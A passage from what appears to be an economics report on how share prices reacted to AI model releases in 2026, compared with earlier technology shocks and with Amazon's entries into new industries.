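| Borri and colleagues | Yes, 65 releases | Yes, by returns over the previous 13 weeks | Partly: weeks without releases | Daily |

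Borri and colleagues come closest, because they treat the gap between high-beta and low-beta firms as a single portfolio and judge it by how much it varies from one release to the next. Correlation between firms is therefore not a problem. But their releases are not fully independent either. Their chart follows each of the 29 frontier releases for 16 trading days, and these windows add up to 464 days in a sample of roughly 520. Unless the releases were spaced almost evenly, many of the windows must overlap, and leading developers often release models close together, as on 5 February.

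Their study also doesn't estimate how much of software's fall in February came from Cowork, and their sample has only two months of 2026 after the first Cowork release.

Green, Li and Papanikolaou's ranking of firms by how easily they can deliver their products digitally is more useful for answering that question, because it predicts which firms AI should displace. It needs to predict how far shares fall as well as which ones fall, because Thomson Reuters fell about as much as RELX despite depending far more on legal products. Testing the ranking on the 24 February plugins as well, when the sector was rising, would show whether it predicts losses from AI releases or only which shares fall when investors are selling software.

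## Did investors overreact?

Even if a release caused a fall, the fall may have been the wrong size. The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January 2026 and its low in April, yet by 6 October it was up 5% for the year. Jose reports that several analysts took the recovery as a sign that investors had been too afraid. They may be right, but software companies also reported good news that summer, which could have raised prices even if the earlier fear was reasonable.

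A price move is an overreaction if it later reverses without new information, and an underreaction if it later continues without new information. For example, suppose the invented vendor's share falls from $100 to $80 on a release, and nobody learns anything new about the vendor over the next year. If the price drifts back to $95, investors had marked it down $15 too far. If it drifts down to $70, they hadn't marked it down far enough.

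### Evidence from before AI

Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler ran the best-known test of overreaction in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (1985). Using New York Stock Exchange returns from 1926 to 1982, they picked the 35 shares that had done worst over three years and the 35 that had done best, then followed both groups for the next three years. They repeated this over successive three-year periods. On average, the losers later beat the market by 19.6%, and the winners trailed it by 5.0%. They concluded that investors had been too pessimistic about the losers and too optimistic about the winners.

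Other economists objected that a company whose shares have collapsed is riskier to own, so investors may just have demanded a higher return for holding it. Underreaction is also common. After unexpectedly good profits, for example, a share tends to keep rising for weeks. Fama reviewed the research on both patterns in 1998 and found underreaction about as often as overreaction, as he would expect if the patterns were due to chance. History therefore gives little reason to assume that any particular big fall will reverse.

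Prices can also move a long way on old news. In *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001), Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev describe the case of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. Its shares closed at about $12 on Friday 1 May 1998. That Sunday, the New York Times ran an article about cancer research involving EntreMed, and on Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed near $52. But *Nature* and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the research more than five months earlier.

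EntreMed's shares still closed above $30 in the three weeks that followed. So a price can move for no good reason and not reverse, at least for a while. To judge whether the price falls after AI releases were overreactions, we need to know what investors learned on the day as well as what prices did next.

### Three falls with little news behind them

IBM's 13% fall on 23 February followed Anthropic's blog post about modernising Cobol programs. IBM had announced its own AI tool for translating Cobol into Java in 2023, so investors already knew that AI could do some of this work. They learned from the post that a strong rival was interested in it too.

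As a rough calculation, suppose a third of IBM's value came from mainframes and the services around them. A 13% fall would then be justified only if investors had raised their estimate of the chance of losing all of that business by 39 percentage points in a day. That is a large increase for a blog post to cause, though the wider sell-off that Monday accounted for some of the fall.

IBM regained 2.8% the next day (Fintool, 2026), less than a fifth of what it had lost. The eight vendors in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* averaged an abnormal return of −0.9% over 24 and 25 February, so they did not recover quickly either.

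Logistics shares fell on 12 February after Algorhythm, a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines, said its software let freight companies handle far more loads without hiring more staff. Fortune (2026) lists logistics among the sectors that investors sold that week. A company's claim about its own product is weak evidence. Even if the claim were true, it's not obvious that logistics shares should fall, because freight companies could use the software to save labour themselves.

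Other small companies had a similar effect that week. Zaruko's *The "AI Scare Trade"* (2026) reports that shares in insurance brokers fell after a start-up launched an insurance app built with ChatGPT, and shares in wealth managers fell after another launched an AI tool for tax planning.

Citrini Research's essay contained even less news. Bousquette describes it as a hypothetical scenario, so it contained no new facts about what companies earn. Investors could still have had a good reason to respond to it. Working out what known facts imply takes effort, and the essay may have changed the minds of investors who hadn't done so. But some may have sold only because they expected others to sell, in which case prices should have recovered soon afterwards.

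Software shares rose the next day, 24 February, but Anthropic also held an event that day about its partnerships with software companies, including Thomson Reuters, FactSet and Salesforce. Adam Crisafulli, an analyst at Vital Knowledge, told Fintool that the event emphasised partnership over displacement. The rebound may have been a response to the event, so it doesn't prove that Monday's selling was a mistake.

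### The recoveries of 2026

Software shares changed direction several more times during the year. We can compare each change with what investors learned around that time to tell whether they were correcting an earlier overreaction or responding to news.

| When | What prices did | What investors learned |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 24 February | S&P software index up more than 4% | Anthropic's partnerships with software companies |
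| 13–14 April | iShares software fund up 6.4% in two days | Very little about the companies |
| Later in spring | Software index recovers further | Good first-quarter results |
| June | Renewed falls | Accenture's lower forecast |
| July–September | Best quarter for the software index since 2020 | Good second-quarter results, and higher forecasts from Salesforce and Snowflake |
| 8 September | Software index down 1.4% | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
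| October–November | Software gives up its gain for the year | No single event, but technology shares fell sharply in November |
| 3 December | Salesforce down 4.9% | A weak sales forecast |

The April turn looks most like a pure reversal. The iShares fund closed on Friday 10 April at its lowest level since November 2023, then rose 6.4% in two days. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that some investors were buying because the shares had become cheap. Software companies were trading at about 21 times their expected profits, compared with an average of 34 over the past ten years. Salesforce was trading at below 13 times, compared with its own average of 45. Analysts had raised their forecasts of 2027 profit growth only slightly, from 15.7% at the end of February to 16.5%.

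But AI was not the only reason prices had fallen. Saxo (2026) also blames worries about private credit and a Middle East oil price shock that revived fears of inflation. By late March, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen at least 10% from its peak. Some of April's rebound may have come from relief about oil and interest rates.

Company results explain the summer recovery much better. The iShares fund rose 13%, from $90.21 on 30 June, according to FinancialContent's *iShares S&P Software Index Fund (NYSE:IGV) Stock Quote* (2026), to $101.85 on 26 August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives*. In late August, Salesforce reported 11% revenue growth and raised its forecasts for the year, and its shares rose as much as 14% after hours, according to 第一财经. Snowflake's product revenue grew 37%, and its shares jumped more than 20%.

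These results also contained evidence on whether vendors could make money from agents, which had worried investors in February. Salesforce's annual recurring revenue from its agent and data products had more than tripled to almost $3.9 billion. ServiceNow had begun charging customers when outside agents used data in its system. None of this was known in February, so a higher price in August doesn't mean that the lower price in February was wrong.

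A company's own news can quickly change how investors value it. Jose names Accenture's strong results as one cause of the recovery by October, less than four months after the company's worst day on the stock market.

#### How much of the recovery came from profits?

Advisor Perspectives reports that the iShares fund was still down 24% for the year after its two-day bounce in April, so it must have been down about 29% at its low. Recovering from a 29% loss takes a gain of about 40%. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on 13 October that a software fund had gained 41% since April. If that was the iShares fund, or one much like it, the fund was back to about where it began the year.

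Over roughly the same months, analysts raised their forecasts of 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. That made expected profits 6% higher (1.206/1.138), which accounts for about a sixth of the recovery. The rest came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit, because they had either become more confident about profits in distant years or begun to accept a lower return.

This supports the idea that the April price was too low, but doesn't prove it. Good results can make investors more confident about distant years, just as Accenture's small cut in June made them less confident.

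#### The recovery left out many of the companies that fell

The recovery of the index hides large differences between companies. هيربرت (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic on 26 November, gives these changes since the start of the year:

| Company | What it sells | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Security software | +89% |
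| CrowdStrike | Security software | +72% |
| Salesforce | Customer records and sales software | down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design software | down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | −58% |

Security companies gained because investors expect AI to make hacking more common, which raises demand for what they sell. Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit were among the first to fall when Anthropic launched Cowork in January, and they were still far below where they started the year. Intuit fell another 12% on 26 August alone, as fears about AI spread from its tax program to its accounting program. The index therefore does not show that investors were wrong about these companies.

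By late November, software shares in the S&P 500 were slightly down for the year, but they had done better than chip shares, which had soared in the first half and then collapsed. Max Uleer, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, said investors now saw chips as they had seen software six to nine months earlier.

Market reactions in the first days of December were mixed. On 2 December, Salesforce reported profit of $4.14 a share, against an expected $3.44. But it forecast sales of $12.14–12.29 billion for the next quarter, below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected, and Wheatley reports that the shares fell more than 10% after hours. Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble* reports that they closed the next day down only 4.9%, so roughly half of the fall had disappeared within a day. Snowflake's product revenue grew 45%, even faster than in August, but 24/7 Wall St.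 shows that its shares barely moved, presumably because investors already expected the growth.

The Nasdaq then lost 2.3% on Friday 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026), so software indices were probably close to their early January level or slightly below it.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both Chinese AI models came close to the best American ones, and both are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run them. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares how share prices moved after each release.

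| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but the companies that lost most were different. Taboga attributes the difference to what investors learned from each release. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model, o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, compared with the $79 million that Stanford's AI Index estimated for GPT-4. If good models needed so little computing power, AI companies would buy fewer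 chips, so Nvidia's shares fell.

Kimi K3 was about as good as the leading models but only somewhat cheaper. Running it through a standard set of tests cost 29% less than running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors learned of one more good supplier at roughly the existing price, which mattered most to Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax that depend on selling similar models. Alibaba and Tencent also build models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares hardly moved.

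So a forecaster who had only the S&P 500 figures would think investors had received the same news twice.

#### Old news again

DeepSeek released R1 on a Monday, but prices moved mainly between that Friday and the next Monday. By then investors had seen download and usage figures and other people's analyses of the model. DeepSeek had published the training cost even earlier, in a December 2024 technical report. This looks a little like the EntreMed case, with prices responding to wider attention as much as to the facts.

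The delay also creates a problem for event studies. In their list of 65 releases, Borri and colleagues date R1 to 27 January, the day the market reacted, instead of the day DeepSeek released it. This is sensible if investors only noticed the model then, but choosing the date by the price reaction guarantees that the study will find one.

#### What happened to chip demand

Demand for chips grew after January 2025, even though investors who sold Nvidia that month expected cheaper AI to reduce it. Taboga estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models led people to use AI much more, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that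 more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Reasoning models and agents also need more tokens for each task.

Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% on 28 January, recovering about two fifths of the previous day's loss. They fell again in the spring, when tariffs worried investors, but by the end of June 2025 they were above their price before the DeepSeek fall.

The rebound on the 28th is the best evidence of overreaction, because investors had learned very little overnight. The later recovery is weaker evidence, since it came with months of strong sales that nobody could have been sure of in January. Investors turned out to be wrong about chip demand, but their forecast may still have been reasonable given what they knew at the time.

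Neither episode isolates the effect of the AI releases. Companies were publishing quarterly results both times, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga doesn't try to separate these causes, and warns that the effect of the releases could even have been larger than the falls, because good news may have offset part of it.

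### Panic or correction?

The strongest argument that investors overreacted is that profit forecasts rose while share prices fell. Emily Roland, a strategist at Manulife John Hancock Investments, said in April that "the fear has gotten ahead of the fundamentals". Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Jose in October that the disruption had come much more slowly than some on Wall Street had expected.

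But those forecasts are less convincing than they look because they don't cover terminal value, which was the main worry. Strategists at banks and fund managers also tend to benefit when people buy shares, and Advisor Perspectives notes that Wall Street had repeatedly been wrong in saying that software shares had hit bottom.

Deutsche Bank argued in February that the falls corrected earlier optimism, according to Fortune. This explains some of the fall. In July 2025, software shares traded at almost 40 times expected profits. Returning to the ten-year average of 34 would have meant a fall of about 15%, if profits stayed the same. By April, the multiple had fallen by almost half, to 21. Investors must have been expecting something much worse than a return to normal, unless the average was too high after a decade of fast growth.

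Shares do not always recover after a sharp fall. Chegg's fell 48% in May 2023, to around $9, and were below $2 by the end of 2024. Judged by that later price, investors had underreacted in May 2023.

Even if investors had priced every vendor correctly, we would expect some to recover and others to collapse. If each of many vendors has a 32% chance of ruin, as in the earlier example, a 20% fall is fair for all of them, but about two thirds will later recover fully and the rest will lose most of their value. The original fall would seem too large if we looked only at the survivors, and too small if we looked only at companies like Chegg. Whether investors overreacted depends on the average outcome for all the shares that fell.

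The release studies give a little evidence over a very short period. After allowing for the market, Borri and colleagues' high-beta firms beat their low-beta firms by 0.7% in the two days from a frontier release, and the gap grew to 1.2% by five trading days after it. On average, the reaction continued over the first week instead of reversing. But a reversal could still come later, since the first real doubts about the February falls took weeks to affect prices and De Bondt and Thaler's reversals took years.

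### A test that could settle it

Researchers could test for overreaction by listing AI releases in advance and picking out every share that lost at least 10% more than the market within three days of a release. They would follow all of these shares for three years, including those of companies that went bankrupt, compare them with similarly risky shares, and record how analysts' forecasts changed. If the shares did better than the comparison group while forecasts stayed the same, investors had overreacted. If they did worse, investors had underreacted. If prices and forecasts rose together, the recovery was probably a response to new facts.

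Too few independent episodes have occurred so far for this test to work. Suppose 50 software shares each lose 15% after a release, and a typical share's return over the next year, after allowing for the market, has a standard deviation of 35%. With a correlation of 0.3, the 50 firms again count as only 3.2 independent ones, so the standard error of their average return is 35%/√3.2, or about 20%. Undoing a 15% fall takes a gain of 17.6%, so even a complete reversal would be less than one standard error and could easily be chance. Researchers would need about five separate sell-offs of this size, with different causes, to detect a complete reversal at the usual 5% level.

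Until then, the best guess is that investors had pushed the whole sector's share prices down too far by April, because prices had fallen much more than any forecast had and then recovered much faster than profits grew. Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit show no similar sign of overreaction, as their shares were still far below their January prices in late November. For the logistics firms and IBM, the trigger was weak enough to suspect overreaction, but a weak trigger alone can't establish it.

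Even if investors did overreact, that would not mean that agents are spreading slowly. Yicai reports that Salesforce counted 3.2 billion separate tasks completed by agents on its systems in the quarter to July, 97% more than in the previous quarter. Investors were buying software shares again that summer, and they seem to have become more confident that vendors could charge for the agents' work.

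## Did share prices time earlier technologies correctly?

Unlike AI agents, several earlier technologies have been around long enough for us to check whether investors marked down the companies that later suffered, and whether the damage came as soon as the prices implied.

### Computers and the crash of 1973–74

American shares collapsed in 1973–74 and stayed low for a decade. Jovanovic (2000) reports in *Technology and the Stock Market* that the total value of listed companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974. The S&P 500's price-earnings ratio fell from 19.5 to 7.5 in two years.

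Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, blamed computers for the fall in share prices. By late 1972 Intel had developed its second computer chip, and within two years a capable programmer could use an affordable personal computer for calculations that used to need a mainframe. They argue that investors realised large companies would be slow to give up their old equipment and methods, and marked down their shares. The companies that would gain from computers were still small and private, so the stock market didn't include their value until a decade later. Microsoft, for example, first sold shares to the public in 1986. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, model this delay. In their model, new equipment takes years to displace old equipment, but the old equipment loses value as soon as investors see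 the new kind coming.

Jovanovic gives several pieces of evidence:

- Shares fell furthest in industries that used a lot of information technology, and service companies did worse than many manufacturers.
- Households spent more, although falling shares had made them poorer. This makes sense if they expected higher incomes later.
- Shares in small companies, which had less invested in the old ways of working, beat the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982.
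- Companies that were already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996.

If this account is right, investors identified the losers, but the losses didn't last. By 1990 the large companies had caught up with the small ones, which Jovanovic takes as a sign that they had adapted to computers.

The timing was much worse. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) quotes a 2006 speech in which the economist Ben Bernanke put the growth of output per hour at about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s until about 1995, and 2.5% a year from then until 2000. Reading the crash of 1974 as a forecast that computers would soon transform work would therefore have been about 20 years early. For the invented vendor from earlier sections, a halved share price would fit certain ruin after about 15 years. Counting from 1974, that would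 be 1989, when the established companies had already been recovering for about three years.

#### The oil shock

The crash also coincided with the oil embargo of October 1973. Real energy prices rose 34% over 1973–74, and by 1981 they were 2.1 times their 1972 level. Jovanovic doubts that the oil shock caused the crash, because oil was a small part of most companies' costs and share prices in energy-intensive industries did not fall further than others.

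Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, argue that the oil crisis lowered share prices by making it worthwhile for companies to switch to machinery that used less energy, which reduced the value of their old machinery. In their model, this lowers the market's value by 24%, almost half of the actual fall. If they are right, share prices should have fallen most in 1973–74 in the industries that later cut their energy use most. The data lean that way, but the correlation is only 0.276, so later energy savings explain about 8% of the differences between industries in how far share prices fell.

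Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, tested the computer explanation with a similar model. In the model, news that a better technology was coming did not change the value of existing companies relative to their assets. The technology's arrival could lower this ratio as much as it fell in 1974, but only if investment doubled and the economy boomed, whereas the real economy stagnated. When the model included the actual productivity slowdown in older industries, it fit the wider economy and produced a 20% fall.

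The same paper reports that every broad industry lost at least 30% of its market value between 1972 and 1974. The heaviest users of computers may have fallen furthest, but investors were selling almost everything. Computers probably explain part of the crash, but Greenwood and Jovanovic made their case 25 years later, when the computer boom was obvious. An investor in 1974 would have had far less reason to read those prices as a forecast about computers.

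### The internet boom

Pástor and Veronesi report that the Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. The older companies on the New York and American exchanges rose and fell much less.

The internet kept spreading while the shares collapsed, so the crash did not mean that the internet had failed. The number of web servers more than doubled, from about 30 million in mid-2001 to 65 million in mid-2005. Online shopping spread slowly. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, but online shops still made less than a tenth of American retail sales in 2017. Investors in early 2000 were right that the internet would change retailing and many other businesses, but the prices they paid made sense only if it happened much sooner.

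Jovanovic's article came out in June 2000, three months after the Nasdaq peaked. He compared internet companies with companies that went public in the 1920s, when electricity and cars were spreading. Despite the crash of 1929 and the Depression, the 1920s group was worth nearly $1.5 trillion by 1998, more than the companies from any earlier decade. He concluded that the surviving internet companies would more than make up for the failures. That was a reasonable view of the direction over several decades, but Nasdaq investors lost about three quarters of their money over roughly the next two years.

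#### How rational prices can rise and then fall

Pástor and Veronesi propose an explanation for the boom and bust in which investors behave rationally throughout, whereas the usual explanation is that they got carried away.

Their model has an old economy, which uses existing technology, and a tiny new economy, which uses the new one. Nobody knows how much the new technology will raise productivity, so investors learn by watching the new companies. At some point the old economy must decide whether to switch. It does so if the expected yearly gain in productivity, G, is large enough:

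G ≥ −ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)·A·σ²

κ is the fraction of capital lost in switching, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A grows with the time left to benefit. The first term spreads the cost of switching over that time. The second is the extra gain people require for taking the risk. With the model's standard settings, including a switching cost of 10%, the threshold is about 4 percentage points a year, in an economy whose capital otherwise produces about 12% a year.

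Early on, a new technology affects only a few small companies. Investors can diversify away the risk, so good news pushes up those companies' share prices. As more good news arrives, the whole economy becomes likely to switch to the technology. Everyone's income will then depend on how well it works, and investors can no longer diversify away the risk. They demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

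Suppose a young internet company has the same figures as the invented vendor, with an expected payment of $5 next year, 4% growth, a 9% discount rate and a share price of $100. Good news raises the expected payment to $6 and the price to $120. More good news raises the payment to $6.50, but it also makes it nearly certain that the economy will depend on the internet, so investors now want a return of 11%. The price falls to 6.50/(0.11 − 0.04), or about $93, although the expected payment is 30% higher than at the start.

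Shares in the old economy also fall, with a sharp drop when the new technology first appears, because companies may have to pay to switch to it and will face more risk if they do.

Investors in the model never expect the fall. Across 50,000 simulations, they earned, on average, the return they expected. The rise and fall appears only in the simulations where the economy ends up adopting the technology.

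Several patterns in the data fit the model. Between 1997 and mid-2002 the Nasdaq's beta (how strongly it moves with the older companies' shares) doubled from 1.0 to 2.0, a sign that the risk had spread to the whole economy. Productivity growth then rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that large-scale adoption of the internet had become certain by 2002, when share prices hit bottom. They find a similar pattern for American railways. Railway shares fell further than others up to 1857, about when large-scale adoption of railways looked assured.

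#### Does the model explain the internet crash?

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) reran the model and found that the price falls only if the decision date is fixed in advance. Just before a fixed deadline, a little good news can change the outlook from never switching to switching now, so the risk jumps. If companies can switch whenever they like, each piece of good news only brings the expected date a little closer, so the risk builds gradually. The good news about payments then outweighs the risk, and prices rise throughout.

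Pástor and Veronesi reported that free timing made little difference. But they checked the ratio of price to book value (the capital a company owns). That ratio can fall while the price rises if book value grows faster.

The model also requires expected profits to keep rising while prices fall. Gutierrez and Ready examined analysts' forecasts and actual results for internet companies and found that profits fell steeply along with share prices. Investors were getting ordinary bad news about those companies, which makes the crash look more like a correction of excessive optimism.

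If Pástor and Veronesi are right, a fall in AI suppliers' shares could mean that adoption has become more certain. In Gutierrez and Ready's data, which end in December 2025, AI companies' share prices and profits were still rising together. Chip shares collapsed in the second half of 2026, which allows a new test. If analysts were raising their profit forecasts for chipmakers during the fall, Pástor and Veronesi's model would gain some support.

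### When Amazon entered an industry

The closest parallels to the AI releases are Amazon's announcements that it was entering a new business. As with the Cowork plugins, investors sold shares in the existing companies when a powerful newcomer arrived, without knowing how many customers it would win.

| Announcement | Rivals' falls by the close | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of Whole Foods, 16 June 2017 | Supervalu −14.4%, Kroger −9.2%, Costco −7.2%, Target −5.1%, Walmart −4.7% | Five years later, Kroger, Costco and Target shares had more than doubled, and Walmart's were up by about half |
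| Health venture with Berkshire Hathaway and JPMorgan, 30 January 2018 | Cigna −7.2%, Anthem −5.3%, UnitedHealth −4.3%, Express Scripts −3.2% | The venture closed in 2021, and five years after the announcement UnitedHealth and Anthem shares had about doubled |
| Purchase of PillPack, 28 June 2018 | Rite Aid −11%, Walgreens −9.9%, CVS −6.1%, Express Scripts −1.4% | By the start of 2024, Walgreens shares were down by more than half and Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy |

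#### Whole Foods

Amazon already sold some food online before its deal with Whole Foods, an upmarket grocery chain. Fox Business' *Grocery store stocks plummet after Amazon-Whole Foods deal* reports that even CVS, mainly a pharmacy chain, closed down 3.8%.

Kroger's shares had fallen 19% the day before the announcement, their worst day since 1999 (WTVR, 2017). The two days together took the stock from about $30 to $22.29, and nearly three quarters of that loss came on the first day. An event window starting one day early would be misleading, as it would be for Microsoft, which fell the day before the plugins.

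Shares in rival grocers fell again on 24 August, when Amazon said it would cut prices at Whole Foods. *Amazon Cutting Whole Foods’ Prices Cost Other Grocers $11 Billion In Value* (Shen, 2017) reports falls of 7.6% at Kroger, 7% at Sprouts and 5% at Costco. Although price cuts were an obvious move for Amazon, investors had not expected them, or not so soon.

Over the following five years the S&P 500 rose by about half. Walmart roughly kept pace with it, and the other three large chains did much better. Investors who sold Costco or Target because of Amazon gave up large gains. Some of those gains came from the pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen in 2017, but nothing in the record suggests that Amazon was driving these chains out of business.

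#### The health venture

In January 2018, Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway and JPMorgan said they would set up a company to find better and cheaper health care for their own American employees. The venture was still in early planning, but health shares as a whole fell 2.1% that day, the most of any sector (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018). By the end of the week, the S&P's health care index was down 4.8%, though the wider market was falling too (Fortune, 2021).

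The venture, later called Haven, tested ways to make primary care easier to reach and insurance easier to understand. It ended its independent operations in February 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Berkshire, JPMorgan Closing Down Joint Healthcare Venture* (2021). Investors had marked down companies that served much of the country because of a plan to help the staff of three employers.

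Still, the falls might have been fair at the time, since Cigna's 7.2% fall is consistent with a 10% chance that the company would lose 72% of its value.

#### PillPack

PillPack was an online pharmacy that sorted patients' pills into packets and posted them. Investors valued it at only about $360 million in 2016, but it had licences to ship prescriptions to all 50 states. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Amazon buying online druggist* (2018) reports that getting these licences had been one of the main obstacles for Amazon. Walgreens' chief executive, Stefano Pessina, said his company had known PillPack was for sale and that physical pharmacies would remain very important.

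Drugstore shares later fell sharply. Walgreens closed at $59.70 on the day of the announcement. Darwin Research Group gives prices of $26.65 at the start of 2024 and $12.10 that June, which was 80% below the announcement-day close six years earlier. Wahba (2025) reports that the company was worth $100 billion in 2015 and later agreed to sell itself to a private equity firm.

Investors who sold drugstore shares in 2018 picked companies that did later struggle, but Amazon does not seem to have been the main cause. Prescription sales grew from $59.5 billion at CVS and $57.8 billion at Walgreens in 2017 to roughly $91 billion each in 2023, according to Axios' *The "Amazon effect" on pharmacy isn't about medicine* (2025). The figures come from different sources, and some of the growth may reflect higher drug prices, but they make a mass departure of customers to Amazon unlikely. Axios calls Amazon's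 pharmacy an existential threat to these chains, but not the reason for their immediate crisis.

Investors who sold Walgreens shares in 2018 were right that the company would decline, but it declined mostly for reasons other than online pharmacies. A forecaster looking back in 2024 could therefore have wrongly credited them with predicting the effect of online pharmacies. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake about a software vendor whose shares fell in February 2026 and whose business later shrinks.

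### What investors can tell from a patent

Economists have also used share prices to value individual inventions. When a company receives a patent, its shares often have a positive abnormal return, and multiplying that return by the company's market value gives a rough dollar value for the patent. Patents with larger reactions later receive more citations from other patents, which is good evidence that investors can tell important inventions from minor ones within days, at least on average across a very large number of patents.

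*Measuring Creative Destruction*, by Kakhbod and colleagues, uses the patent values from this method to measure displacement. Two of the paper's four authors helped develop the method in 2017. To calculate a firm's exposure, the paper takes every other firm's recent patents and multiplies their value, as a share of that other firm's assets, by their similarity to the technology the first firm relies on. It then adds up the results. Suppose a firm has two rivals. One has patents worth 10% of its assets and a similarity of 0.6, and the other has patents worth 5% and a similarity of 0.2. The firm's exposure is 0.6 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 7%.

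In data for 1997–2019, firms with one standard deviation more exposure had profit growth about 11% lower after one year and 29% lower after five. On average, less than 40% of the five-year shortfall came in the first year.

Averages like this are little help in predicting when any one company will suffer. Kodak was more exposed than about 80% of consumer-goods firms in 1997–2000, as digital cameras threatened film, but it did not go bankrupt until 2012. Ford's exposure rose from the 39th percentile of car companies in 1997–2000 to the 68th in 2017–19, as electric cars improved, while Tesla's was at the 39th in 2017–19.

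The measure also misses some companies that lost ground. Cisco's share of the market for network switches fell from about 62% in 2013 to 55% in 2017, yet the company's measured exposure stayed below its industry's median the whole time. Retail ranks among the least exposed industries because new ways of doing business are often not patented, so the measure would have given little warning about Amazon. It may miss much of the threat from AI agents for the same reason, since a start-up can build a rival product on someone else's model without patenting anything.

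Kakhbod and colleagues also found that the gaps between firms widened in industries with more displacement, although those industries did not become more productive on average. A sector's share index would hide most of that effect, as the software index hid the difference between CrowdStrike and Intuit in 2026.

### Direction and speed

| Episode | Did investors mark down the right companies? | Did they get the speed right? |
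|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1973–74 | Partly, but nearly every industry fell, and large companies later recovered | No, the main productivity gains came about 20 years later |
| Internet, 1996–2002 | They were right that it would spread, but overpaid for the companies spreading it | No, too fast in 2000 |
| Whole Foods, 2017 | Mostly no | No sign of the expected damage within five years |
| Health venture, 2018 | No | The threat never arrived |
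| PillPack, 2018 | Yes, though mainly for other reasons | Drugstores declined within about five years, but Amazon was not the main cause |

Investors predicted the direction of change better than its speed, though their record on direction was mixed. They did best with broad changes, such as the spread of the internet, and worst when they had to identify which companies a single announcement would hurt. This makes the February 2026 share price falls over AI plugins a doubtful guide to when legal or financial work will be automated.

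These cases are also a selected sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often investors are right. Economists study computers, railways and the internet because those technologies succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi mention airships and direct-current motors as technologies that survived only on a small scale. Histories of technology rarely record investors' hopes and fears about such inventions. The Amazon episodes are famous because rivals' shares fell sharply on the day, so they are no more representative than the reaction to the Cowork plugins.

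## Do market-based measures predict what firms do next?

It will be years before we can judge the February 2026 falls with the hindsight we have on Whole Foods or PillPack, but we can already check one prediction. If share prices contain information about automation, firms whose shares respond most to the spread of AI agents should later recruit differently from other firms. The most direct test so far is Borri and colleagues' November 2026 paper on agents and jobs.

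### From agent use to agentic beta

Agentic tokens, those in responses that end with a tool call, first appear in OpenRouter's records in January 2025.

| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 15.4% |
| June 2025 | 9.7 | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
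| February 2026 | 47.9 | 21.5 | 44.8% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 120.2 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

Agentic use more than doubled in May 2025, then almost halved in June. The share stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% until September. It rose every month after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 29 September 2025.

To connect this growth to individual firms, Borri and colleagues fit each firm's last 26 weekly returns to

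R = a + β·G + b·Rm

G is the week's growth in agentic tokens, and β is the firm's agentic beta. A firm has a positive agentic beta if its shares tend to beat the market model's prediction in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast. Agentic beta has a correlation of about 0.6 with AI beta, which is based on all AI use.

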